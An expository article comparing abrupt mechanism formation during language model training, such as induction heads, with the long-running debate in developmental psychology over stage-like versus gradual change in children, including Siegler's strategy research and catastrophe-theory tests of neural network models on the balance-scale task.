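# Abrupt mechanism formation and smooth capability gains in AI training

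## What does it mean for a mechanism to form abruptly while behaviour improves smoothly?

A mechanism is a set of connected parts in a neural network that together carry out an identifiable computation. It forms abruptly when it appears within a short stretch of training. Researchers have found mechanisms that form this way in language models whose average error falls smoothly for almost all of training. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) write that because the overall error curve stays smooth despite these breakthroughs, people treat them as curiosities and the rest of training as predictable. The puzzle matters to anyone who wants to predict what a model will be able to do. Developmental psychologists have long debated a similar question about children, whose thinking can seem to change in leaps although they learn a little every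 day.

### Training, loss and checkpoints

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Training compares those probabilities with the token that actually came next. The loss on that token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it, measured in nats, so a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 nats and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6 nats.

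After each batch of text, an algorithm adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would lower the loss. In its simplest form, the rule is θ_new = θ_old − η∇L(θ_old), where θ is the weights, L is the loss, ∇L is the slope of the loss, and η is the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of the step. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained a public family of language models for 143,000 steps each, at about 2.1 million tokens a step, or about 300 billion tokens per model. They saved copies of each model's weights, called checkpoints, at 154 points in training. The usual training curve plots aggregate loss, the loss averaged over a whole dataset, against steps or tokens.

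### How an induction head works

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each position in the text, and each layer updates those numbers by adding to them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes attention heads as the parts that move information from one position to another. For each position, a head computes a query and compares it with a key from every position it can look back to. The better a key matches the query, the more information the head takes from that key's position.

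Take the string "lamp fork moss lamp fork". The next token ought to be "moss", and two heads in different layers can get there together:

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head looks one position back from every token and writes down what it finds. The third position now holds "moss" and also the fact that "fork" came just before.
2. In a later layer, the induction head sits at the final "fork". Its query matches keys that carry the mark "fork came just before", so it attends to the third position.
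3. The induction head copies what stands there, which raises the probability of "moss".

Elhage and colleagues explain that the induction head's keys come from tokens shifted one place back. Without the previous-token head, the induction head would find the earlier "fork" but could not move to the token that followed it, so ordinary one-layer transformers never develop the mechanism. The rule works for any tokens, even random ones, because it does not depend on which words tend to go together.

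### How researchers identify a mechanism

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, used that last property. They gave models a sequence of random tokens, repeated it, and scored each head by whether it attended to the token that had followed the current one in the first copy. A head can score highly on this test even if the model doesn't depend on it, so they also removed heads and ran the models again. In small attention-only models, almost all of the benefit from earlier context came from induction heads. They did not remove heads in their full-scale models.

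Removing a mechanism can give a misleading result when the model has other routes to the same answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), therefore separates two tests. A mechanism is necessary if removing it damages the behaviour, and sufficient if it can produce the behaviour while everything outside it runs on values from a different input. Few mechanisms pass both tests cleanly, and a typical mechanism accounts for 60–80% of the variation in the behaviour.

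Transplants come closer to showing sufficiency. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) describes the standard case, in which researchers run a model on a sentence about the Eiffel Tower, save one component's output, and insert it while the model processes a sentence about the Colosseum. If the answer flips from Rome to Paris, that component carries the relevant information. Researchers can also make transplants between training checkpoints. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) took attention patterns from the first checkpoint at which a Pythia model could do a task and imposed them on the checkpoint before it. Changing up to 16 attention heads closed most of the performance gap between the two checkpoints.

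A method that takes less work is the probe, a small classifier used to predict some property from a network's internal numbers. Kendiukhov warns that probes show only that the information is present, and the model may not use it.

### Three levels and two axes

"Sudden" can describe a change in the weights, a mechanism or behaviour, and a change may be sudden in one but not the others. Training changes the weights in small steps by design. A mechanism depends on many weights at once, and small steps can have uneven effects on it. Suppose an attention head divides its attention among 500 positions, and the match score of the right position rises steadily above the others, which all have equal scores. At a lead of 2 the right position gets 1.5% of the attention, at a lead of 4 it gets 10%, and at 8.4 it gets 90%. Most of the change in the head's attention therefore happens in the second half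 of the score's steady rise.

Behaviour is whatever shows in a model's outputs, and one can measure it finely (the probability of a single token) or coarsely (accuracy on a test, or aggregate loss). *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (2024) also distinguishes the internal structure that emerges from the change in capability that an observer sees. Barez and colleagues add that these two changes need not happen at the same time or be equally abrupt.

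*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that an ability can appear over the course of training as well as with increasing model size. A jump during training means that one model can do something at step 3,000 that it could not do at step 2,000. A jump with size means that a larger model can do something a smaller one cannot, which is how *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) defines an emergent ability.

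In experiments, abilities have changed differently over the course of training than across model sizes. Olsson and colleagues measured how much better models predict the 500th token of a text than the 50th. This advantage jumped from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 early in training, then stayed there, and it settled at about the same value for nearly every model size above one layer. Baherwani and colleagues studied a task that required repeating a sequence. Each successful run acquired the ability sharply, but at a moment that depended on the seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices. Some of the smaller models never acquired it, while all ten runs at each of the two largest sizes did. Sharp acquisition in individual runs can therefore appear as a success rate that rises with model size.

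Graphs that plot scores against computing power need particular care, because computing power grows with both model size and training length. The next point to the right may be the same model later in training or a different model.

### Measuring abruptness

A simple measure divides the time a change takes by the time that came before it:

abruptness = (t90 − t10) / t50

Here t10, t50 and t90 are the times, counted from the start of training, at which the change is 10%, 50% and 90% complete. A low score means a sudden change. A quantity that rises in a straight line throughout training scores (0.9 − 0.1)/0.5 = 1.6. One that rises fast and then levels off exponentially scores about 3.2. One that stays flat at first, then covers the middle 80% of its change in 500 steps, with its midpoint at step 10,000, scores 500/10,000 = 0.05. There is no natural cut-off, but a change that scores well below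 1 can reasonably be called abrupt, because it took far less time than the training that preceded it.

A change can look more abrupt on a graph than its score on this measure suggests. Olsson and colleagues place the improvement in using context at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. If those are the 10% and 90% points, the score is 2.5/3.75, or 0.67, which is sharper than a straight line but not instantaneous. The true score could be higher, since the models may already have had a good part of their final 0.4 nats by 2.5 billion tokens. The same change looks nearly vertical on a graph of the full run because a large model passes through it within the first 1–2% of its training.

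Other definitions focus on other features. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) fits the loss on each token with an S-shaped curve, 1 − σ(λ(t − τ)), scaled to the size of the drop. Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), τ is the learning time (the point of fastest fall), and λ is the sharpness. The curve goes from 10% to 90% of its drop in 2 ln 9/λ, about 4.4/λ, so its abruptness is 4.4/(λτ). Two tokens with equally steep drops therefore get different scores if the model learns one ten times later. Kangaslahti and colleagues instead find the point of greatest acceleration, where the change over the next interval most exceeds the change over the last. This locates the start of a breakthrough but does not measure how long it lasted.

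All of these measures depend on the spacing between checkpoints. After step 512, the Pythia checkpoints are at step 1,000 and every 1,000 steps from there, or every 2.1 billion tokens. A change running from 2.5 to 5 billion tokens would contain only one checkpoint, at step 2,000. If a change begins and ends between steps 2,000 and 3,000, a straight line between the two checkpoints puts 10% of the change at step 2,100 and 90% at step 2,900. This gives a score of 0.32, whether the real change took 900 steps or nine. Between steps 100,000 and 101,000, the same procedure gives 0.008. Late in training, even a steady 1,000-step change will therefore count as extremely abrupt, and the checkpoints cannot show whether it was steady.

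*Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that measuring a small model after each of 50 steps of further training revealed both slow drifts and sharp jumps, which had looked like one kind of transition with less frequent measurements. The result for one test sentence drifted at a learning rate of 0.00002 and jumped at 0.00003.

How abrupt a change looks also depends on the scale of the axis. Researchers often plot training on a logarithmic axis, where each doubling takes up the same width. On a linear axis covering Pythia's 143,000 steps, a change between steps 1,000 and 2,000 occupies 0.7% of the width and looks like a vertical line, while a change between steps 70,000 and 140,000 occupies 49% and looks like a gentle slope. On a logarithmic axis starting at step 1, each occupies 5.8%, so the early change looks about eight times slower than on the linear axis and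 the late one about eight times faster. The abruptness ratio is also the same for both changes (0.53 if the rise is steady), which matches the logarithmic plot. The ratio requires a rise with a clear beginning and end. If a score is still climbing when training stops, its 90% point depends on the choice of stopping point.

### Four combinations

Mechanism and behaviour can each change abruptly or gradually, which gives four possible combinations, each with at least one candidate example. One candidate is grokking, in which a network learns its training examples early but generalises to new ones only much later. Another comes from *Convergent Evolution* (2026), which tracked how language models represent numbers.

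| | Behaviour abrupt | Behaviour gradual |
|---|---|---|
| **Mechanism abrupt** | Repeating a sequence in Pythia models, from Baherwani and colleagues | Carrying a digit in addition, hidden in a smooth loss curve, from Kangaslahti and colleagues |
| **Mechanism gradual** | Grokking in modular arithmetic, as Barez and colleagues describe it | Number representations in language models, from *Convergent Evolution* |

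The two entries on the right are less certain. Kangaslahti and colleagues infer their breakthroughs from changes in loss along particular directions in the weights, without removing or transplanting any component. The gradual improvement in *Convergent Evolution* is in a probe's accuracy, which is only a proxy for behaviour. Even grokking's place in the table depends on the measure used, since *Convergent Evolution* describes the internal structure in grokking as appearing abruptly.

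## Do children develop in stages or through overlapping strategies?

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget (1896–1980) held that children's thinking passes through a fixed series of stages, each a different kind of thinking from the one before. The American psychologist Robert Siegler began his career working within that theory. Siegler (2016) recalls in *Continuity and Change in the Field of Cognitive Development* that his early research tried to understand the changes Piaget had documented and to correct inaccuracies in the theory. He later proposed an alternative, overlapping waves theory, in which a child of any age has several ways of solving the same problem, and development changes how often the child uses each one as well as adding new ones. Both men thought that children acquire new ways of thinking, but they disagreed about how widely a new way of thinking spreads when it arrives and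 what happens to the old ones.

### Piaget's stages

Piaget meant something exact by a stage. According to Noba's *Cognitive Development in Childhood*, an introduction that Siegler wrote, children within a stage reason similarly about many problems that look different on the surface. The stages come in a fixed order, and the thinking in one differs fundamentally from the thinking in the next. Piaget proposed four:

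- **Sensorimotor (birth to 2 years).** Infants think largely by perceiving and handling things.
- **Preoperational (2 to 6 or 7).** Children can use words and drawings as symbols, but they tend to focus on one dimension of a problem.
- **Concrete operational (6 or 7 to 11 or 12).** Children reason logically in most situations, but they cannot yet design a systematic experiment.
- **Formal operational (from 11 or 12).** Adolescents can reason scientifically, though usually only if someone has taught them to.

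Piaget's conservation problems test whether a child understands that reshaping or rearranging something doesn't change how much of it there is. An experimenter pours a glass of water into a taller, thinner glass and asks whether the amount has changed. Children below about 7 generally answer that there is now more water. They also think there is more clay after someone rolls a ball of it into a long sausage, and more coins after someone spreads out a row of them. Piaget thought children made the same error in all three cases, judging by height or length and ignoring everything else that changed.

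If a single way of reasoning produces all three errors, a child who stops making one should stop making the others at about the same time. This is the theory's riskiest prediction, and it has held up worst. Macmillan's *Theme 3*, from a textbook that Siegler co-wrote, reports that children who show preoperational reasoning on some tasks often show concrete operational reasoning on others. Sudden change across a broad range of tasks is rare. Piagetians call this unevenness horizontal décalage, but the name does not explain it. Experience explains some of it. The children of potters in Mexican villages, for example, learn much earlier than other children that reshaping clay does not change the amount.

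The claim that stages come in a fixed order is harder to refute, partly because some skills can only be learned in one order. For example, nobody can count up from 6 before learning to count. When a later skill includes an earlier one, every child will learn them in the same order, whether or not thinking develops in stages.

### Rules on the balance scale

In *Three Aspects of Cognitive Development* (1976), Siegler reused a task from Piaget and his collaborator Bärbel Inhelder. A beam rests on a central support, with evenly spaced pegs along each arm. The experimenter puts weights on one peg on each side, and the child predicts whether the beam will tip left, tip right or balance. To get every problem right, the child has to multiply the number of weights on each side by their distance from the centre and compare the products.

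Siegler wrote down four rules that a child might follow, worked out the answers each rule would give, and assigned each child to the rule that best matched the child's answers, rather than relying on the child's explanations. Later researchers added a fifth possibility, in which the child adds weight and distance instead of multiplying them. Two problems show how the method separates the rules. Problem A has three weights on the second peg to the left and three on the fourth peg to the right. Problem B has four weights on the first peg to the left and two on the third peg to the right. The right side of the scale goes down in both.

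| Rule | What the child does | Problem A | Problem B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule I | Compares weights only | Balance (wrong) | Left (wrong) |
| Rule II | Compares weights, and looks at distance only if the weights are equal | Right | Left (wrong) |
| Rule III | Considers both, but guesses if they conflict | Right | Guess |
| Addition rule | Adds weight and distance on each side (A: 5 against 7; B: 5 against 5) | Right | Balance (wrong) |
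| Rule IV | Multiplies weight by distance (A: 6 against 12; B: 4 against 6) | Right | Right |

The rules also predict that children will sometimes get worse as they learn. *The Balance-Scale Task Revisited* (Hofman, Visser and colleagues, 2015) gives the expected scores. On some problems, one side has more weight, the other has its weights farther from the centre, and the heavier side goes down. Children on Rules I and II get all of these right because they judge these problems by weight alone. Children on Rule III know that distance matters too but can't combine it with weight, so they guess and get about 33% right. This drop could be invisible in a child's total score across all problem types.

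This early work kept much of Piaget's picture, with each child following one rule and older children following more complex ones. But the method assigned every child to a single rule, so it could hardly have shown a child using several. Hofman and colleagues add that the method did not account statistically for careless answers, and that a researcher who fixes the list of rules in advance may miss others that children use.

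### How an average hid five strategies

Simple addition gave Siegler reason to doubt that a child follows one rule at a time. For about fifteen years, psychologists had widely accepted that first and second graders (about 6 to 8 years old) add by the min strategy, counting up from the larger number by the smaller one. For 3 + 6, the child thinks "6, 7, 8, 9". If children do this, the time they take should rise in a straight line with the smaller number, which sets how many counts they make. Siegler recounts in *Transitions in Strategy Choices* that researchers had confirmed this in Europe and North America, in standard and special education, and for individual children as well as groups.

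For a 1987 paper, *The Perils of Averaging Data over Strategies*, Siegler timed young children on simple addition problems and asked how they had solved each one. Averaged over all trials, the times again rose in a straight line with the smaller number. But the children reported using the min strategy, the usual explanation for this pattern, on only 36% of trials. They described five approaches in all, and most children reported using at least three.

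An invented example shows how the average could mislead. Suppose the min strategy takes one second plus one second per count, and the children use it on 36% of trials. On the other 64% they remember the answer, which takes two seconds whatever the numbers are. If the smaller number is m, the average time in seconds is

0.36 × (1 + m) + 0.64 × 2 = 1.64 + 0.36m.

This is a perfectly straight line, even though children don't count up on most trials. A researcher who saw only the line would conclude that children always use the min strategy and take 0.36 seconds per count, but each count actually takes one second.

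Young children may not know how they solved a problem, so Siegler checked their reports against their solution times, grouping the trials by the strategy the child named. When children reported the min strategy, the size of the smaller number accounted for 86% of the variation in their times, a closer fit than earlier studies had found. For every other reported strategy, it accounted for less than 40%. If the reports had been guesswork, the fit would have been similar in both groups of trials.

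Siegler and his colleagues found similar variety in spelling, telling the time, identifying words and recalling lists. This variety persists as children get older. Lemaire and Brun, in *Age-Related Changes in Children's Strategies for Solving Two-Digit Addition Problems*, found that third and fifth graders drew on the same nine strategies for sums such as 34 + 68, but individual fifth graders used more of them than individual third graders.

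### How children choose among strategies

A child with several strategies has to pick one for each problem. Siegler built a computer simulation of that choice, with three strategies for addition: counting from one, the min strategy and retrieval, which means remembering the answer. Each strategy has a strength based on how fast and accurate it has been, both on the problem at hand and on problems in general. The chance of choosing a strategy is its share of the total:

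P(strategy i) = strength of i ÷ sum of the strengths of all strategies.

The simulation links each problem to several possible answers, right and wrong, with different strengths. For 2 + 1, the link to "3" holds 0.80 of the total strength, so retrieval brings up "3" 80% of the time. If the retrieved answer's link is stronger than a set threshold, the simulation gives that answer. Otherwise it picks a strategy again. For a harder sum such as 3 + 5, the strength is spread more evenly over several answers, so the simulation counts more often.

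The same rule explains why children count differently on different problems. On 9 + 1, counting from one takes ten counts and the min strategy takes one. On 5 + 5, the min strategy still takes five, and young children find it harder to count up from 5 than from 1. Kindergarteners and first graders use the min strategy considerably more often on 9 + 1, and more often count from one on 5 + 5. The simulation learned the same preferences from its own speed and errors.

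Counting also gradually makes counting less necessary. Each time a child counts to the right answer, the link between the problem and that answer gets stronger, until eventually the child can remember it. In a simulation of multiplication, 8 of the first 10 answers to 8 × 9 were wrong. Because repeated addition produced 72 more often than any other number, the link to 72 kept growing, and by the end of learning 99% of the answers were correct. The share of answers that come from each strategy shifts a little after each problem, and no single step replaces one strategy with another.

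Siegler acknowledged that the simulation started with its three strategies in place and could not explain where new ones come from.

### Catching a discovery as it happens

To fill the gap, Siegler used the microgenetic method, in which researchers observe the same children many times while a change is happening and analyse their behaviour trial by trial. Researchers who test children only at 4 and again at 6 can learn that they have acquired the min strategy, but not when they first used it or what they did the day after.

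Siegler and Eric Jenkins, a graduate student, selected 4- and 5-year-olds who showed no sign of knowing the min strategy. They gave each child seven addition problems a day for about 30 sessions. They videotaped the children and asked them after each problem how they had solved it, which let them identify the exact trial on which a child first used the min strategy. They published the full study in 1989 as *How Children Discover New Strategies*. Siegler's earlier report on it covers nine children, seven of whom discovered the strategy, some in the first five sessions and others between the 25th and the 30th.

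Some of the children realised that they were doing something new and that it was more efficient. Others did not, and a few said that they had counted from one when they had audibly started from the larger number. The video was needed because relying on verbal reports alone would have dated those children's discoveries too late.

After the children discovered the strategy, they used it on only 15% of the trials on which they counted. Siegler and Jenkins then introduced problems such as 24 + 3 and 2 + 23, which are very hard to solve by counting from one but easy to solve by counting up from the larger number. Within two sessions the share rose to 65%, and it stayed high when the children went back to ordinary problems such as 7 + 4.

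That rise complicates any claim that new strategies always spread slowly, since use can also jump when children get the right problems. The two percentages are hard to interpret, though, because they cover the whole group and so combine two effects. The hard problems led some children to discover the strategy and led others, who already had it, to use it more. Nine children is also a small group, and few 4-year-olds do seven sums a day. Children normally acquire the min strategy at 5 or 6, so the practice probably sped up its development. Siegler and Jenkins had to assume that the practice did not also change how the strategy developed.

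### Overlapping waves theory

Siegler's theory, based on these findings, has three main parts. The first is variability, meaning that at any age a child uses several strategies for the same kind of problem, and may solve it one way today and another tomorrow. The second is adaptive choice, or children's tendency to use each strategy where it works best for them, as with 9 + 1 and 5 + 5. The third is change, which happens in several ways at once. Children discover new strategies, rely more on the advanced ones they already have, match strategies to problems better, and carry out each one faster and with fewer errors.

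Overlapping waves theory gets its name from a graph of how often children use each strategy at each age. Each strategy appears as a wave that rises as children adopt it and falls as they come to prefer others. At any age, several waves overlap. Piaget's stages would look like a staircase on the same graph, with one way of thinking at each step.

In this theory, discovering a strategy and using it are separate processes that can run at very different speeds. Suppose a child in Siegler's simulation has always counted from one, a strategy with a strength of 9, and then discovers the min strategy. Because a new strategy has no record of success, the simulation gives it temporary "novelty points" that let it compete. If these bring its strength to 1, the child will use it on 1 trial in 10. As successes raise its strength to 3, 9 and 27, its share of trials rises to 25%, 50% and 75%.

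If counting from one takes eight seconds and the min strategy four, the child's average time falls from 8 seconds to 7.6, then 7, 6 and 5. (These numbers are invented, and they leave out that the child also gets faster at both strategies.) The child discovered the min strategy on a single trial, but the average drops by only 0.4 seconds at that point, which day-to-day variation could easily hide. Averaging over a class of children who made the discovery on different days would hide the drop further.

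Siegler kept part of Piaget's account, because a new strategy is still a qualitative change. A child who counts up from 6 is doing something different from a child who counts very quickly from 1. A child who stopped using the old strategy as soon as the new one appeared would be evidence against Siegler. Piaget's account would gain support if a child also began to reason differently about water, clay and balance scales in the same few weeks.

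### How stage theorists have replied

Some of Piaget's defenders reply that his critics confuse stages with states. They define a state as what a child does on a given occasion, and a stage as a model that links a sequence of states to the processes that cause them. On this view, a child who solves one conservation problem and fails another shows only that performance varies, and testing alone cannot refute the theory. The distinction is fair, since fatigue or an odd question can make a child fail a problem they understand. But it removes the prediction that made the theory testable. If a child in the concrete operational stage can fail any number of concrete operational tasks, the defenders need some other observation that would show the child is not in that stage.

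Neo-Piagetians, who revised Piaget's theory in response to its critics, gave up more of it. Lancaster University's *Neo-Piagetian theories of cognitive development* explains that they generally don't hold a strong doctrine of stages. They keep the idea that thinking is reorganised through a series of levels, but apply it within one domain at a time. A child could then be at a higher level in number than in moral reasoning. Such a theory is compatible with most of the unevenness that was a problem for Piaget's, but it makes weaker predictions, because progress in one domain no longer implies progress in another.

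Dawson-Tunik, Fischer and Stein, in *Do Stages Belong at the Center of Developmental Theory?*, regard stages as descriptions of what researchers observe. They want the theory to centre instead on principles that explain and predict development. Siegler's simulation is an attempt at that kind of explanation, so the two camps are closer on this point than their names suggest.

IBE-UNESCO's *Cognitive development* reports that older children, and even adults, make systematic errors on problems that seem to need only what younger children or infants have already mastered. It presents these errors as an objection to the view, which some psychologists have argued for, that infants already have the core of adult knowledge and only refine it as they grow. Gradual refinement should not produce such reversals. Overlapping waves theory can explain them more easily, because a child who has a good strategy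 may still choose a bad one.

### What psychologists accept today

Few developmental psychologists now defend Piaget's four stages as he stated them. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Cognitive Development* lists several criticisms, including that his theory underestimates young children, overestimates the logic of adolescents and adults, and does not account for variability in a child's thinking at any one time. Siegler pressed the last of these criticisms. The encyclopedia still lists the broader question, the balance of continuity and discontinuity, as unresolved.

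There is better agreement on where to expect sudden change. Macmillan finds it fairly common in specific skills but rare in broad domains such as intelligence or personality. For example, three-month-olds go from almost no binocular depth perception to nearly adult levels within a week or two, and many toddlers go in a single day from needing support to taking several steps alone.

How researchers measure development also affects whether it looks gradual or sudden. A child measured every six months seems to grow steadily, but daily measurements show occasional days of growth among many days with none. A pass-or-fail test can instead make a gradual change look sudden. Noba gives an example from Piaget's test of object permanence, the understanding that things still exist when they are out of sight. At 6 months, infants will retrieve a hidden toy after a wait of up to two seconds, and at 7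 months, up to four, so their memory for the toy improves gradually. But in Piaget's original version, infants go quite quickly from not reaching for the toy to reaching for it, towards the end of their first year.

The balance scale has the same ambiguity. Some psychologists hold that children never follow separate rules and instead weigh the two cues against each other, giving each more or less importance. Hofman and colleagues turned this idea into a formula:

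θ = αΔw + (1 − α)Δd.

Here Δw is the number of weights on the right minus the number on the left, Δd is the same difference in distance, and α, between 0 and 1, is how much the child relies on weight. The child answers "right" if θ is above a personal threshold, "left" if it is below minus that threshold, and "balance" if it falls between. In problem B, Δw is −2 and Δd is 2, so θ = 2 − 4α. With a threshold of 1, the child answers "left" while α is above 0.75, "balance" between 0.75 and 0.25, and "right" below 0.25. If α drifted slowly downwards, the child would seem to move from Rule I to the addition rule and then to Rule IV without learning any rule.

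Telling the two theories apart requires a child's answers to a full set of problems. If children follow rules, they should do equally well on all problems of the same type, but if they weigh the cues, the exact numbers should matter. Hofman and colleagues compared statistical models of both kinds on two sets of data. For 779 children who took a paper test, a model with distinct rules fitted best. For 808 children who played an online version with feedback, rewards and a 20-second limit, the best model was a hybrid, in which children fell into distinct groups but the exact numbers also affected their answers. The format may not fully explain this difference, because the online players were also younger. About two thirds of them were under 10, compared with just over a quarter of the children who took the paper test.

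## Can a learner that changes gradually appear to move in stages?

A child who relies a little more on distance each month can seem to switch from one balance-scale rule to another, as the formula that Hofman and colleagues tested shows. Neural networks also learn in small steps, and from 1989 psychologists argued over whether a network could reproduce the way children move between rules. To settle that, they needed a way to tell a real jump in behaviour from a fast but continuous acceleration. Charles Brainerd had objected in 1978 that nobody could do this, according to *Modeling developmental transitions in adaptive resonance theory* (Raijmakers and Molenaar, 2004).

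### The cusp model

Catastrophe theory is a branch of mathematics that describes how a system can jump when the conditions acting on it change smoothly. Han van der Maas and Peter Molenaar, of the University of Amsterdam, applied one of its models, the cusp, to child development in 1992. Van der Maas and Molenaar (1995) explain it further in *Catastrophe analysis of discontinuous development*. In the cusp, two conditions, a and b, control a behaviour x, such as a test score. For any given a and b, x settles at a low point of

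V = ¼x⁴ − ½bx² − ax,

much as a ball settles in a valley. The ground is level wherever the slope of V is zero, which gives

x³ − bx − a = 0.

If 27a² is less than 4b³, this equation has three solutions. Two are valleys, where x can stay, and the third is the hilltop between them. If 27a² is greater than 4b³, there is only one valley.

With b = 3, there are two valleys when a is between −2 and 2. The table shows x while a rises slowly from −3 to 3 and then falls back.

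| a | x while a rises | x while a falls |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | −2.10 | −2.10 |
| −1 | −1.88 | 1.53 |
| 0 | −1.73 | 1.73 |
| 1 | −1.53 | 1.88 |
| 3 | 2.10 | 2.10 |

As a increases, x rises gradually from −2.10 to −1. At a = 2 the lower valley disappears and x jumps from −1 to 2. As a decreases again, x stays in the upper valley until that valley disappears at a = −2, where x drops from 1 to −2. With b = −3, the same changes in a produce no jump, and x rises and falls smoothly along a single path.

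Van der Maas and Molenaar list eight signs of a true discontinuity, called catastrophe flags, and this path contains four of them:

- **Sudden jump:** x leaps from −1 to 2 when a reaches 2.
- **Hysteresis:** x jumps up at a = 2 but does not drop again until a = −2.
- **Bimodality:** if many children have values of a between −2 and 2, their scores form two clusters.
- **Inaccessibility:** x never settles between −1 and 1.

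Another flag is divergence, in which children who start out almost alike end up in different valleys as b grows. The remaining flags are signs of instability near a jump. Behaviour fluctuates more (anomalous variance), small disturbances cause large swings (divergence of linear response), and recovery from them takes longer (critical slowing down). Three of the eight flags can also appear outside the region with two valleys, so they may give warning of a transition.

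Van der Maas and Molenaar accept that a fast acceleration can also produce two clusters of scores or a sudden jump, but they regard hysteresis and divergence as unique to catastrophe models. These two flags are therefore their best answer to Brainerd. Failing to find hysteresis would not refute the model, though, because random disturbances can push x over the hilltop before its valley disappears, which brings the upward and downward jumps closer together.

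Their own study shows how hard it is to detect a jump. They gave 101 children aged 6 to 10 a computer version of Piaget's water-pouring problem in 11 sessions over seven months. Twenty-four switched sharply to correct strategies. When the researchers lined up those 24 records at the switch, a step fitted the scores much better than a straight line. But selecting children who had jumped and aligning their records at the jump biases the comparison towards a step. The sessions were also about three weeks apart, so a change that took two weeks could look the same as one that took a minute.

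### Looking for the flags on the balance scale

In 2001 Brenda Jansen and van der Maas looked for five of the flags in children's move from Rule I to Rule II. A child using Rule I compares only the weights, and a child using Rule II also looks at distance if the weights are equal. Schapiro and McClelland describe the experiment and reanalyse its data in *A connectionist model of a continuous developmental transition in the balance scale task* (2009).

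Jansen and van der Maas gave 314 children aged 6 to 10 a paper test of 40 problems, without telling them which answers were right. The most important part was a series of nine problems with equal weights on both sides. The weights on one side were farther from the centre, by one peg in the first problem, then by two, and so on up to five and back down to one. A child using Rule I should answer "balance" every time, and a child using Rule II should get all nine right. The researchers expected a child close to adopting Rule II to notice distance only once the difference became large.

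About a third of the children behaved as Rule I predicts and another third as Rule II predicts. Twenty-six (8.3%) began to answer correctly as the difference grew and continued to the end of the series, which counts as a sudden jump. Seven (2.2%) showed hysteresis, switching to correct answers at one difference and later switching back at a smaller one. Eleven (3.5%) switched in both directions at the same difference, a pattern called the Maxwell convention. This pattern is not a catastrophe flag, because a child who simply finds large differences easier to notice would produce it too.

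The children also took a test with five scored problems before and after the series. Rule I predicts a score of 1 and Rule II a score of 4. The scores clustered at those two values, with fewer in between. Jansen and van der Maas therefore found four of their five flags, all except divergence, and concluded that the transition was discontinuous.

That conclusion depends most on hysteresis, which only seven children showed. Some of the sudden jumps may also have come from repetition. In a control series, the distances stayed the same and only the shade of the weights changed, but nine children switched from wrong answers to right ones and kept to them. No child showed hysteresis in that series.

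### A network learns the balance scale

The psychologist James McClelland had already built a neural network that learned the task, as part of the general account of development in his 1989 report *Parallel distributed processing*. According to Schapiro and McClelland, the network's twenty input units represent the number of weights on each side and their distance from the centre. Two hidden units receive only the weight information, and two others receive only the distance information. All four connect to two output units, one for each side of the scale.

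The training set has all 625 combinations of one to five weights at a distance of one to five on each side, plus nine extra copies of each of the 125 problems with equal distances. The extra copies lead the network to rely on weight first, as young children do. After each problem, the training algorithm slightly changes the network's connection strengths, without giving it any rules.

The researchers read the answer from the activation of the output unit for the left side, which varies between 0 and 1. An activation above 2/3 counts as "left", one below 1/3 as "right", and anything between as "balance". A rise from 0.66 to 0.67 therefore changes the answer from "balance" to "left".

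Schapiro and McClelland trained ten copies of the 1989 network and gave each one a slightly shortened version of Jansen and van der Maas's test at 56 points in training, treating each of the 560 sessions as one child. The scores clustered at 1 and 4, as the children's had, which confirms that bimodality is weak evidence for rules. But the network never showed a sudden jump or hysteresis.

Raijmakers, Van Koten and Molenaar had reported a similar failure in 1996, in *On the validity of simulating stagewise development by means of PDP networks* (PDP, or parallel distributed processing, was a name for neural networks of this kind). They repeated McClelland's simulations, applied tests from catastrophe theory, and found no evidence of stage transitions. They concluded that such networks could not reproduce what the same kind of analysis had found in children.

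The 1989 network could not have shown hysteresis, which requires different answers to the same problem depending on whether the variable being tested is rising or falling. McClelland froze the network's connections during testing, so it gave the same answer to a problem every time, regardless of what came before. In *Dynamical and Connectionist Approaches to Development*, Thomas, McClelland and colleagues reply that the model was meant to explain change over long periods and left out what happens within a test. They admit that the original account did not identify this as a simplification.

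### Adding noise and attention

Schapiro and McClelland then made two additions to the network, both active only during testing. One was random noise in the input to each unit, so that the same problem would not always produce exactly the same activation. The other was a form of attention. They multiplied the input to the hidden units by a number called the gain, with one gain for weight and another for distance, so that a hidden unit's activation became

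activation = 1/(1 + e^(−gain × input)).

Both gains start at 1. After each problem, the network's own answer is treated as the correct one, and the gains shift slightly to make that answer more definite. For example, if the two output units have activations of 0.83 and 0.21, the answer counts as "left", and the gains change in the direction that would bring the activations closer to 1 and 0.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can produce a sudden jump. Suppose the correct side's activation is 0.5 + 0.15 × gain × distance difference, and the answer counts as correct only if the activation exceeds 2/3. With a gain of 1, a difference of one peg gives 0.65, which counts as "balance", and a difference of two gives 0.80, which counts as correct. If the correct answers then raise the gain to 1.2, a difference of one gives 0.68, which also counts as correct. The network will then solve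 the final problem in the series, even though it got the identical first problem wrong. Its answers look like a switch from Rule I to Rule II, but its sensitivity to distance has grown by only a fifth.

The extended network showed both of the missing flags, at rates close to the children's:

| Pattern in the series | Children (314) | 1989 network (560 sessions) | Extended network (1,680 sessions) |
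|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden jump | 8.3% | 0% | 5.2% |
| Hysteresis | 2.2% | 0% | 2.0% |
| Maxwell convention | 3.5% | 16.3% | 5.5% |

Schapiro and McClelland conclude that small, continuous changes can produce the flags, and that most children probably change this way. Their best evidence comes from the tests before and after the series. Of the 54 children who started with a score of 1 and improved, 31 reached only 2 or 3, which should not happen if they had switched cleanly to Rule II.

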